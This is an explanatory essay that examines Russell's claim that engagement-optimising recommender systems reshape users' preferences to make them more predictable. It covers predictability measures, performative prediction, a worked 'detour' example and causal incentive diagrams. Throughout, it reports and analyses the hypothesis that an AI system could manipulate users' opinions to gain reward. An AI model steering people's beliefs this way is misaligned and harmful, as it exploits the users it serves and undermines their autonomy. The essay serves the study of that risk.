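# Whether recommender systems make people's opinions and behaviour more predictable, and how to test it

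## What is claimed, and what would have to be true?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or the films on a Netflix home page. Companies mostly tune these systems to raise engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, likes and viewing time. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping artificial intelligence under human control, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed that a system rewarded for clicks does better "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to learn what the user likes and supply it. The system can show a predictable user items she is likely to click on, which brings in revenue. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click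 on, so a system built only to collect clicks could push people towards the extremes. The consequences he listed include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

Russell's argument rests on how recommender algorithms learn, not on how intelligent they are. In the longer quotation from the book in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he says they "aren't particularly intelligent" but matter because they influence billions of people directly.

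### How a recommender system works

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes how Facebook recommends posts. The system first gathers some of the public posts on Facebook, excluding those that break the company's rules. It then collects signals about each post, including what the user has recently engaged with. It uses these signals to predict how likely she is to be interested or to engage, and uses those predictions to decide what she sees and in what order. The signals can include a user's age, job, location and marital status as well as past clicks, according to Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* places Netflix's film recommendations and Amazon's product recommendations in the same class of algorithm.

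The scoring itself is often a weighted sum. A model estimates the probability of each kind of response, and a formula multiplies each probability by a weight for how much the company thinks that response is worth; the software company Preamble gives this account in *Beyond Engagement Aligning Algorithmic Recommendations With Prosocial Goals*. For a user *u* and an item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ · P(like) + *w*₂ · P(comment) + …

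Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 15 (invented numbers). A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. An angry political clip has an 8 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68. The clip ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to like it.

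Engineers can train such a system in several ways, and the differences matter a lot for Russell's claim. In supervised prediction, they fit a model to a log of which items people saw and whether they clicked. The model only predicts clicks, and a separate rule ranks the items. A bandit algorithm learns from the results of its own choices. It sometimes shows an item of uncertain appeal to find out how people respond, but in its standard form it assumes that the items it shows today don't affect the people who use the system tomorrow. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption and trains the system by trial and error to maximise total reward over time, so a video that gets few clicks today can still be worth showing if the people who watch it click more next week.

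Supervised systems and standard bandits are usually myopic, meaning they optimise only for the response to the item they are about to show. Reinforcement learning can produce a long-horizon system, which also optimises for the item's effect on later responses. Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its own reward. This is the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, and his argument is easiest to follow for a long-horizon system. It is much less obvious whether a myopic system could end up behaving the same way.

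All of these systems learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what someone thinks or feels. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks because a friend is waiting for test results. The results are reassuring and she loses interest, but her feed may keep showing her material about the illness. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problem is more basic than any one platform's incentives. Platforms infer what users want from what they do, and many users seem to regret the time they spend there.

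It helps to distinguish behaviour, preferences and opinions. Behaviour is what a person does, which the platform records. A preference is a tendency to choose some items over others, which researchers usually infer from behaviour. An opinion is what someone believes or favours on some matter, which researchers find out by asking. Behaviour can change without opinions changing, as when someone watches twice as much political video as last year but gives the same answer to every survey question.

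### Three links

Russell's claim needs three things to be true. Feeds have to change people's opinions (he writes about preferences, but his political examples concern opinions too). The change has to make people's later behaviour easier to predict. And the system has to make the change because it makes their behaviour more predictable.

Suppose a woman with moderate views watches a mix of cookery, football and evening news, and a year later watches only partisan video. It may be that none of the three links holds, because an election campaign or new friends changed her and the feed then adjusted to her. But even if the feed changed her, and she would still be a moderate with a different feed, she may be no easier to predict than before. Her old viewing may have been very regular, with the same two cookery channels in the same order, whereas her choice among forty partisan clips now depends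 on the day's news. In that case the first link holds and the second fails.

Or perhaps she really has become easier to predict. Someone who offered her the same twenty videos in January and in December, knowing equally much about her each time, would predict her choices better in December. Even then, the third link can fail. The system may have shown her each partisan clip because she was likely to click on it. Her later predictability would then be real, and perhaps profitable, but it would have played no part in the selection.

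Evidence for one link is therefore weak evidence for the next. An experiment in which a feed changes people's opinions supports the first link but does not settle the other two. The third link concerns why the system selects what it does, so no amount of data about users alone can establish it.

Russell's premise about extreme users is separate from the basic mechanism. A system that gained from predictable users could do equally well by turning the same woman into a devoted watcher of chess videos. So rising polarisation would not by itself confirm Russell's claim, and a finding that feeds do not affect polarisation would count more against his premise about extreme users than against the basic mechanism.

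### The simpler explanation

In April 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable seemed hard to him, and he expected any gain from it to be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from just showing people what they would already click on.

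A commenter called reallyeli then offered the obvious alternative, which is that people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. Seeing it may well make them more radical, and reallyeli allowed that the process could reinforce itself. On this account the first link holds, the second may hold, and the third is false. This account is simpler than Russell's and explains the woman's year just as well, and Freitas-Groff said he could not see Russell's reason for rejecting it.

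The best reply in the thread came from a commenter called nora, who argued that the pressure towards Russell's strategy is strong if people's preferences are malleable in the way he supposes and the algorithms are strong enough to detect this. She thought both conditions were likely to hold. Freitas-Groff had an argument against the second. Changing someone presumably takes a great many recommendations, and the immediate clicks on those videos should count for far more in the system's reward than any resulting change in the viewer. That seems right for a single user, but it is less convincing for a platform with a billion users, where an effect too small to notice in one person can still show up in the data.

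Some of the disagreement was about what counts as changing a preference. Freitas-Groff observed that someone introduced to a new YouTube channel becomes more likely to click on its later videos, but she has only learned that the channel exists. He took Russell to be making the stronger claim that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same. Ozzie Gooen, another participant, thought information and preference were hard to separate, and asked which of the two a division over abortion would come under. If preferences are just tendencies to choose, then discovering the channel did change the viewer's preferences, and a weak version of Russell's claim is quite easy to believe. The alarming version requires a change in her that would remain even if she had the same information and options as everyone else.

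The commenters also argued over whether an algorithm can radicalise people "intentionally". Sam Clarke thought the word was beside the point, because what matters is whether changing users is a good way to score well in training. reallyeli then dropped the word and asked whether training would still have produced a system that shows as much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. If it would, the gain in predictability doesn't explain why the system shows so much of it. The guess in the thread was that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. Nobody there had data to settle it. Freitas-Groff sketched an experiment comparing the predictability of people with and without exposure to a recommender system, but it would have tested only the first two links.

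How to fix the system depends on which explanation is right, though the difference may not matter to the woman in the example. If the system recommends extreme clips simply because they get clicks today, the scoring is at fault. Engineers could give comments less weight, mark down extreme material, or reward what users later say they were glad to have seen. Making the system more short-sighted would achieve nothing, because it already optimises only for the next click. If Russell is right, marking down political extremes would leave the system with an incentive to make people more predictable, and it might do so with celebrity gossip or betting tips instead. The remedy would then be to remove that incentive, either by making the system short-sighted or by penalising changes in its users.

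### Zuboff, Pariser and Russell's later statements

Readers often confuse Russell's claim with those of two other writers. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), argued that technology companies trade in forecasts of what people will do, and that competition for better forecasts drives them to nudge and herd people towards the forecast outcome, since the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. This is close to Russell's second link, but in her account companies steer people as a business strategy, and their target is behaviour, whatever people believe. Internal company documents could support her claim but would not settle Russell's, which concerns what an optimising process can arrive at without anyone having planned it. Eli Pariser, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), argued that personalised filters surround each person with material that fits her past clicks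 and hide the rest. Such a bubble can form around someone who never changes. Pariser also worried about a loop in which people's clicks shape what they see and what they see shapes their interests, which amounts to the first link, but his argument does not depend on the system gaining from more predictable users. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) noted in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* that the evidence for filter bubbles is mixed, and almost every paper seems to define them differently.

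Russell has continued to make the claim, with varying confidence. Asked in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) whether algorithms are destroying society, he answered that "we actually don't know", because the social media companies hold the facts. He then said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He was similarly cautious in his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. He wrote that theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" the effect, that "common sense" suggests more extreme users are more predictable, and that the companies' secrecy prevents the large-scale experiments that would test the effect. The only paper he cited in support was *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts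 in Recommender Systems* (2022), which he wrote with Carroll, Dragan and other colleagues.

Russell dropped the qualifications in December 2023. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum on AI, lists recommender systems that gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to make them "more predictable consumers of content" among the risks that researchers have "studied extensively". He cited no new evidence there and referred readers to the July testimony for details, so the July wording is a better guide to what he had shown.

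Russell's description of the changed user also varies. In the book and in both Senate documents she is more predictable, but in the 2022 interview she is "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever the system sends her, which is a different property. A user who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to a company that depends on clicks. If she goes from clicking on one item in twenty to clicking on one in two, with no pattern, she becomes far more susceptible but much harder to predict, because a guess of "no click" used to be right 95 per cent of the time and is now right half the time. Russell's argument needs a user who clicks often, and on items that the system can identify beforehand.

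## What does it mean for a person to become more predictable?

Predictability here means how accurately a forecaster could predict a person's next choice, with the options and the data about her held fixed. The usual measures agree in simple cases but can differ widely when a person has many items to choose from, and all of them can show an increase in predictability when the person has not changed.

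### Entropy, the Fano limit and log loss

Suppose a platform shows a woman one video at a time, and she either clicks on it or does not. The forecaster knows how often she clicks but has no information that helps distinguish one video from another. Her probability of clicking is 0.5 in January, 0.8 in June and 0.9 in December.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain her next response is. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If she clicks with probability *p*, the entropy is

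H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

In January this comes to exactly 1 bit. In June it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits, and in December it is 0.47 bits.

The order of her choices matters too. Someone who clicks on every other video has a click rate of 0.5, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict her perfectly. Researchers therefore often estimate entropy from the whole sequence, using a method from file compression. At each point, they count how many choices they must read before they have a run that has not occurred earlier. Long counts mean that the person often repeats herself, so her entropy is low. The estimate converges on the true value only as the sequence becomes very long, so it may be inaccurate for users with short histories.

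Entropy is not itself an accuracy. Fano's inequality, a result in information theory, converts it into an upper limit on the accuracy that any forecaster could reach. If a person chooses among *N* items and her choices have entropy H, the limit Π is the solution of

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

The right-hand side is the entropy of someone who picks her favourite item with probability Π and is equally likely to pick any of the others. This is the highest entropy possible for someone who picks her favourite that often, so a person with entropy H cannot pick her favourite more often than Π. With two options the last term is zero, and the limits for the woman are 50, 80 and 90 per cent. A forecaster reaches them by always guessing the more likely response. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, credit this use of the inequality to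 Song and colleagues, who applied it to mobile-phone data and calculated a theoretical upper limit of 93 per cent on how accurately people's movements can be predicted.

The Fano limit can be far too high when there are many options. Suppose a man chooses at random among four channels, with equal probability, and ignores everything else. His entropy is 2 bits, and nobody can correctly predict his next choice more than 25 per cent of the time. If the platform carries only those four channels, the Fano limit is also 25 per cent. With 20 channels the limit rises to 73 per cent, and with 1,000 it rises to 86 per cent, although his behaviour is the same.

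Xu, Ding and Li (2026) used simulated users to demonstrate the problem in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*. The Fano estimate rose when they increased the number of items, even though they held the best achievable accuracy constant. They propose 2^(−H) instead, which doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue and correctly gives 25 per cent for the man with four channels. But it is a lower limit, and for the woman in December it gives 72 per cent when the right answer is 90. On eleven real datasets, their measure ranked the difficulty of prediction slightly more accurately than the Fano limit did (its rank correlation with the best models' accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the Fano limit). The Fano limit therefore seems usable for ranking datasets, but a figure such as "86 per cent predictable" means very little unless the number of items is also given.

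Making forecasts and checking them is more direct. Researchers fit a model to some of a person's choices and test it on others that they held out. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the model gets right. Log loss also takes account of confidence. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In June, a forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits when the woman clicks and 2.32 bits when she does not, which averages 0.72. A forecaster who puts the chance of a click at 0.99 is still right 80 per cent of the time, but his average log loss is 1.34 bits because each miss adds 6.64 bits to his total.

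*Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) splits log loss into entropy, which depends only on the person, and divergence, which grows as the forecasts move away from the person's true probabilities. The table compares a forecaster who knows the woman's click rate with one who always predicts 0.5, and also includes a user who rarely clicks.

| Chance of a click | Entropy (bits) | Fano limit and best accuracy | Log loss when the forecaster knows the rate | Log loss when the forecaster always says 0.5 |
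|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 90% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 80% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 90% | 0.47 | 1.00 |

In June the uninformed forecaster's loss of 1 bit consists of 0.72 bits of entropy and 0.28 bits of error. If he learns her click rate, his loss falls to 0.72 bits, although she hasn't changed. The platform's loss would fall by the same amount if its forecasts had always matched her click rate and that rate had moved from 0.5 to 0.8. Only the second case could be steering, and log loss alone cannot distinguish the two cases because nobody knows a real person's true probabilities.

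### Predictability, engagement and satisfaction

A user who clicks 10 per cent of the time is exactly as predictable as one who clicks 90 per cent of the time. But if each is shown 1,000 videos, the first will click about 100 times and the second about 900. At a cent per click, the company earns about $1 from the first user and $9 from the second.

For the user who went from clicking on one item in twenty to one in two, entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit per item, so her clicks are harder to predict from her click rate alone. They may still be easy to predict from what the items are about. Suppose half of a user's feed is football and half is cookery, and she clicks on all the football and none of the cookery. Her click rate is 0.5, but a forecaster who can see each item's topic can predict every click correctly, and the platform can fill her feed with football.

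Companies often adjust for the click rate. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's advertising models, reports normalised entropy, a measure from *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). It is the log loss divided by the entropy of the average click rate, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1 and a more informative model scores less. If we use the woman's own click rate as the average, her score is 1 in January, June and December. She has therefore become much more predictable by entropy but not by normalised entropy. Researchers who chose between these measures after seeing their results could report either conclusion.

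Papers on recommender systems also tend to treat being easy to predict and being easy to satisfy as the same thing. In *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) count a list of recommendations as successful if the user clicks on or buys something, and they estimate the limit on that success from how regular people's past choices are. But a man who would be equally happy to watch any of twenty videos is easy to satisfy and hard to predict. If he sees all twenty at once, the best guess about which he will pick is right 5 per cent of the time. A woman who watches only one chess teacher is easy to predict, but a platform without that teacher cannot satisfy her.

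A feed could make money by broadening people's tastes, which matters for Russell's claim that recommender systems make people more predictable. If someone comes to enjoy twice as many kinds of video, she will be satisfied with almost anything the system shows her, but her choice from a varied selection will be harder to predict. This change would benefit the company but is the opposite of the one Russell describes.

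### False signs of predictability

The most ordinary reason forecasts improve is that the platform has more data about each user. In their 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues found that very active users were more predictable than less active ones. They suggested that long histories make stable preferences easier to detect and that active users may have narrower interests, but their comparison cannot separate these two explanations. Researchers can control for the amount of data by giving the forecaster the same number of past choices, from a period of the same length, each time they measure predictability. The length of the period matters because earlier work found shoppers less predictable in the short run than in the long run.

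People can also seem more predictable because the forecasting model has improved. Hou and colleagues compared their model with an older one, Wukong, on the same users' advertising data. The new model's advantage in normalised entropy was 0.31 per cent at the smallest amount of computation and 0.79 per cent at the largest, although the models at different sizes also used different information about users and advertisements. Those gains look small, but an effect of feeds on people might be small too, so a platform that replaced its model during the year could easily mistake a better model for more predictable people. Researchers can avoid this by using the same forecasting method at both dates and refitting it each time with the same amount of data, since a model that learned people's habits in January will be out of date by December.

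A narrower menu can also make someone's choices easier to predict without changing her tastes. If she likes twenty videos equally and the platform offers all of them, her choice has an entropy of 4.3 bits and the best guess is right 5 per cent of the time. If the platform offers only four of them, the entropy drops to 2 bits and the best guess is right 25 per cent of the time. She would be as hard to predict as before if the platform restored the other sixteen. Researchers can control for this with a probe slate, a fixed set of items they show to every participant whatever her own feed contains. Keeping the set fixed also prevents the opposite mistake, because a larger catalogue alone can raise the Fano limit.

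Average prediction accuracy can also rise because erratic users leave. If 50 users click with probability 0.9 and another 50 with probability 0.5, the best possible average accuracy is 70 per cent. If 30 of the erratic users quit, it rises to 79 per cent, although no individual has become more predictable. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Xu and colleagues found in the same 2026 study that people who seek out unusual items and people who use a service little are harder to predict. A company might well lose such people first, but the study did not examine who left. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the same people throughout, including those who stop using the platform.

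The hardest case is a user who changes her clicks on purpose to train the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, so participants' actions could not affect what they heard next, and only the instructions differed.

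The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study concerned the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing about how the algorithm worked. People in the "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the "listening time" group. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

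Participants who were told that likes matter were probably not pressing the button only to oblige the experimenter. The "listening time" group gave three fewer likes and dislikes than the group with no information, although its instructions did not mention them. Participants who expected recommendations also used the pause, back and skip-ahead controls more, although nobody had said the algorithm would use these. In a survey afterwards, 53 per cent said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. Nearly half reported doing similar things on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too many of them.

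Choosing strategically to influence recommendations could make people look more or less predictable, though Cen and colleagues did not measure this. A listener who likes jazz and pop equally, but clicks only on jazz to shape her recommendations, looks perfectly predictable. Another who hides her fondness for one singer may look more erratic than she is. Researchers can control for this by measuring choices that participants know will not affect their recommendations, and by letting them watch or hear what they choose so that they have a reason to choose honestly. Some participants may still choose strategically out of habit. Cen and colleagues suspected that some who expected no recommendations did so because they were used to it elsewhere.

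### Predictable opinions

For opinions, predictability can mean how well someone could guess one of a person's attitudes from her others, which political scientists call belief constraint. Suppose half the population supports stricter gun control and half supports legal abortion. If the two attitudes are unrelated, knowing a person's view on guns doesn't help in guessing her view on abortion, and the guess is right 50 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of people either support both or oppose both, the guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, the same as for the woman's clicks in June.

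Philip Converse made the idea central to the study of public opinion with a 1964 essay arguing that most Americans' views were only weakly related to one another. Hare (2021) notes in *Constrained Citizens?* that the correlations between pairs of attitudes in Converse's data were rarely above 0.3. With a correlation of 0.3, the guess in the guns and abortion example would be right 65 per cent of the time.

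Hare then examined how constraint had changed between 1980 and 2016, using 24,059 responses to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. He estimated how closely each of fifteen political issues was tied to a single left–right dimension, allowing the ties to vary over time. None of the ties weakened, and several became much stronger. Abortion had almost no connection to the left–right dimension in the 1980s, but by 2016 it was about as closely tied to it as defence spending. In 2016, people who took little interest in politics were as constrained on several issues as the most engaged respondents had been in the 1980s and 1990s.

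It has therefore become easier to guess one of an American's opinions from the others, but this trend started long before social media feeds existed. Hare connects it mainly to the growing distance between the parties, which makes it clearer to voters which positions go together. A researcher who surveyed Facebook users in 2006 and again in 2016 would probably have found the same trend even if Facebook had no effect on them, so testing for an effect requires a comparison group with a different feed over the same period. Hare's respondents were also different people in each survey, so his results describe the electorate and cannot show that any particular person became more predictable.

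How constrained a person's opinions appear depends on the model, as with clicks. In *The Structure of Political Choices*, Marble and Tyler (2021) argue that researchers have confused a lack of constraint with having more than one political dimension. A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs looks inconsistent on a left–right scale, but a model with separate dimensions for economic and social questions might predict her answers very well. They measure constraint by cross-validation, testing how well a model predicts answers they left out when fitting it. They found that one dimension was enough for Americans in general, and that politicians were more constrained than the public.

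A person's opinions can become more constrained without her clicks becoming easier to predict. Someone with perfectly consistent conservative views may click on liberal videos to argue in the comments, or ignore politics online altogether. Constraint could still be useful to a platform, because it reduces the data needed to make predictions. If views on guns and abortion go together, a few clicks on videos about guns are enough to predict which videos about abortion a new user will want to watch.

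## Why would a ranking system gain from more predictable users?

A recommender system gains from predictable users when it can show only a few items at a time. Suppose a viewer wants football on half of her visits to an app and cookery on the other half, in no particular order. The app puts one video at the top of the screen, and she clicks on it only if it matches what she wants. Whichever topic the app picks, she clicks half the time. If she later comes to want football on 80 per cent of her visits, the app can show football every time and get a click on 80 per cent of them. The extra clicks come entirely from her being easier to predict, since each visit still has exactly one topic she would click on.

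The gain from predictability disappears if the app shows two videos side by side, because one of them always matches. Most feeds fall in between, since people can scroll past what they don't want but won't scroll forever. Predictability should therefore help a service that plays one video at a time more than it helps a long feed that people skim.

### Learning and steering

A recommender system's predictions can change what its users do. If it predicts that someone will like a video and puts it at the top of her screen, she becomes more likely to watch it. Forecasters usually assume that their forecasts have no such effect, which is safe when they are predicting rain. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls a forecast's influence on its outcome performativity, and traces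 the study of it in machine learning to work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020.

Such a system has two ways to reduce its loss, meaning its average forecasting error. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate them by comparing the loss before and after deployment. The ex-ante loss is a model's error on people as they were when the company collected its data. The ex-post loss is its error on people once the model is running and may have changed them. Write R(φ, θ) for the error of a new model θ on the population that the old model φ left behind. The ex-post loss of the new model is then R(θ, θ), and

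R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The company reduces the first term by learning, which means fitting its model to its current users. The term in brackets is the effect of steering, which is the change in error caused by changes in the users.

Suppose model A mispredicts 30 per cent of current users' choices and does not change those users (the numbers are invented). Model B mispredicts 34 per cent at first, but its recommendations change people so that after a few months it mispredicts only 22 per cent, a steering term of minus 12 points. A company that trains on old logs would pick A because it predicts current users better, but a company that knew what would happen after deployment would pick B.

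A company that is free to steer never does worse on its own loss than one that only learns, because it can still choose A. This follows from the definition of a minimum and does not establish that a model like B exists. It also concerns the company's loss, which may have little to do with what is good for users. Hardt and colleagues point out that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, including clicks, and not only to forecasting error.

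B is also hard to find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can easily check whether a model is stable, meaning that it is the best model for the population it has produced. The company collects new data, retrains, and sees whether the model changes. To know that a model has the lowest ex-post loss, it would have to know what every other model would do to people. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for the model with the lowest ex-post loss. Each round fits a model to people as the previous round left them, and under suitable conditions the process settles on a stable model, which may be far from the one with the lowest ex-post loss. A company can therefore retrain every day on users its feed has changed without ever choosing a model because of how it changes them. To choose models that way, it has to compare what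 happens after each is deployed, for example in randomised experiments.

How much there is to gain from steering depends on how much the company can change people. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power and define it as

P = sup over *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is a user's current data, *z_f*(*u*) is what her data would be if the company took action *f*, and dist measures the gap between them. "Sup" means the largest value that any available action can reach or approach. Suppose the data are weekly minutes of political video, and the company has only two possible changes to its ranking. One would change three users' viewing by 30, 0 and 15 minutes, and the other would change each user's viewing by 5. The company's power is then 15 minutes, the larger of the two average changes.

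Hardt and colleagues prove that a company that only learns has an ex-post loss at most 4*L*P above the best achievable, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data and P is the company's power. A company with no power therefore loses nothing by only learning. Because this is an upper bound, a company with a great deal of power may still gain nothing from using it, if none of the changes it can cause improves its forecasts.

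Power over clicks is also different from power over tastes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a web search experiment in which consistently moving the top result down the page distorted its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. That is a lot of performative power, but the searchers' interests presumably stayed the same, and their clicks would return to the earlier pattern if the original order were restored. Performative power therefore includes the effect of changing how options are presented, even when people's tastes stay the same.

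Competition might limit this power. Hardt and colleagues analyse a simplified market in which a monopolist that personalises its decisions has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. But the people in that model deliberately change how they look to an algorithm to get a favourable decision. They are more like video-makers seeking a better ranking than viewers whose tastes drift, so the result is weak evidence that competition would protect viewers.

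### Forecasts for sale

A company that sells forecasts has a more direct reason to change people. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes how a platform could forecast what its users will do and then push them towards the forecast before anyone checks it. In a fictitious example, a ride-sharing company wants to sell an insurer scores for how much drivers use its app while driving. It gives the insurer forecasts for a sample of drivers a week ahead. During the week, it sends more notifications to drivers who are using the app less than forecast and fewer to those who are using it more. When the insurer checks, the forecasts look accurate, and some of the drivers have become more dangerous.

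Shmueli and Tafti break the expected squared error into parts:

error = noise + (bias + effect)² + variance

Noise is the variation among drivers who look the same to the model. Bias is those drivers' true average minus the average forecast, and variance is how much the forecast would differ with other training data. The effect is the average change that the notifications cause. Suppose the company forecasts 10 uses a day for drivers who would average 6 without notifications, so the bias is −4, and suppose noise is 9 and variance is 1. Without notifications, the error is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. Notifications that add four uses a day cancel the bias and reduce the error to 10. If they also make the drivers more alike, so that noise falls to 4, the error is 5. If they instead add nine uses and noise stays at 9, the drivers average five more uses than forecast and the error rises to 35.

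Only the fall in noise resembles Russell's claim, because drivers who vary less are easier for any model to forecast. Cancelling the bias makes one particular forecast come true, and works only while the notifications continue. Shmueli and Tafti warn that the insurer may find the scores much less accurate for drivers who are not being nudged. They offer no evidence that any platform does this, but they argue that the motive exists and cite a Facebook service that let advertisers target people according to forecasts of their future behaviour.

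### When a detour pays

Feeds mostly earn money from clicks and viewing, so changing users is worthwhile only if it gains more clicks than it loses. Take the viewer who clicks on football or cookery half the time, and suppose the system counts clicks over her next ten visits. If it keeps to those topics, it can expect 5 clicks. She clicks on partisan clips only 20 per cent of the time, but after seeing three of them she would click 80 per cent of the time. If the system shows her partisan clips on all ten visits, it can expect 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.2 clicks.

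The detour costs 0.3 clicks on each of the first three visits and gains 0.3 on each visit after that, so it takes three more visits to recover the loss. If the system counts *H* visits, with *H* at least 3, the detour pays when

0.6 + 0.8(*H* − 3) > 0.5*H*

which simplifies to *H* > 6.

| Visits counted | Clicks from football or cookery | Clicks from partisan clips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
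| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.2 |

A myopic system never gives up clicks now to get more later. On the first visit it compares 0.5 with 0.2 and shows football or cookery. Because she never sees the partisan clips, the comparison is the same on every later visit. If something else changed her tastes, such as a friend sending her the clips, a myopic system that detected this would show her more of them. It would gain clicks from the change without having given up any to cause it.

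Many long-horizon systems have no fixed end point and instead use a discount factor γ, which sets how much a click on the next visit counts relative to one now. With γ = 0, the system is myopic. In this example, with no last visit, the system gains from the detour only if γ³ is greater than one half, or γ is above about 0.79.

The result also depends heavily on how easily people change. If the clips raised her click rate to only 60 per cent, the system would need to count more than 12 visits. If changing her took 300 clips, it would need to count more than 600. If the clips worked on only some viewers, and the system went back to football and cookery for the rest, they would have to work on at least 43 per cent of viewers to produce more clicks in total over ten visits. These figures roughly illustrate Freitas-Groff's objection to Russell.

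The example supports the claim that the system has an incentive to change users, but not the narrower claim that it has an incentive to make them predictable. The system would gain just as much if the three clips made her click 80 per cent of the time on whatever it showed her. Russell's mechanism applies only if the extra clicks come from better guesses, as they do for the viewer who settles on football.

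The detour also looks like ordinary exploration in a user's log. If a system tries three unfamiliar items on a new user and then finds one she loves, her log will also show a few poor visits followed by many good ones, even though her tastes haven't changed and the system has only learned what they are. One user's log is not enough to tell a detour from exploration.

### The path through the user's interests

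Causal influence diagrams can reveal such incentives without our knowing the numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node: squares for decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for the reward, or "utility". An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision means the system has that information when it decides. In the paper's example of a content recommender, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another from her opinions to her clicks, which are the reward.

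A chain of arrows from the decision through some fact X to the reward is what makes possible an instrumental control incentive on X. "Instrumental" means that X is useful only as a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues define the incentive with a thought experiment. Suppose the system keeps its best choice of posts, but the user has the opinions that some other posts would have given her. If her expected clicks would then be different, and this is so for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. In symbols, for some alternative decision *d*,

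E[U with X as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[U]

One hypothesis is that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong feelings.

The definition covers any difference in clicks, whether a gain or a loss, so there can be an incentive on someone's opinions even if changing them would only lose clicks and the best policy is to leave them alone. The diagram also contains no quantities, so the ten-visit system has the same structure whether the detour earns more clicks (6.2 against 5) or fewer because the viewer is harder to change. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives. It is better at ruling an incentive out. If no chain runs through the user's opinions to a reward that the system counts, the system cannot gain by influencing them.

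The method does at least exclude outcomes that would be useful but that the system cannot affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticised an earlier definition under which a chess program always had an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it had no way to cause this. Their definition requires that the system's decision can affect the outcome.

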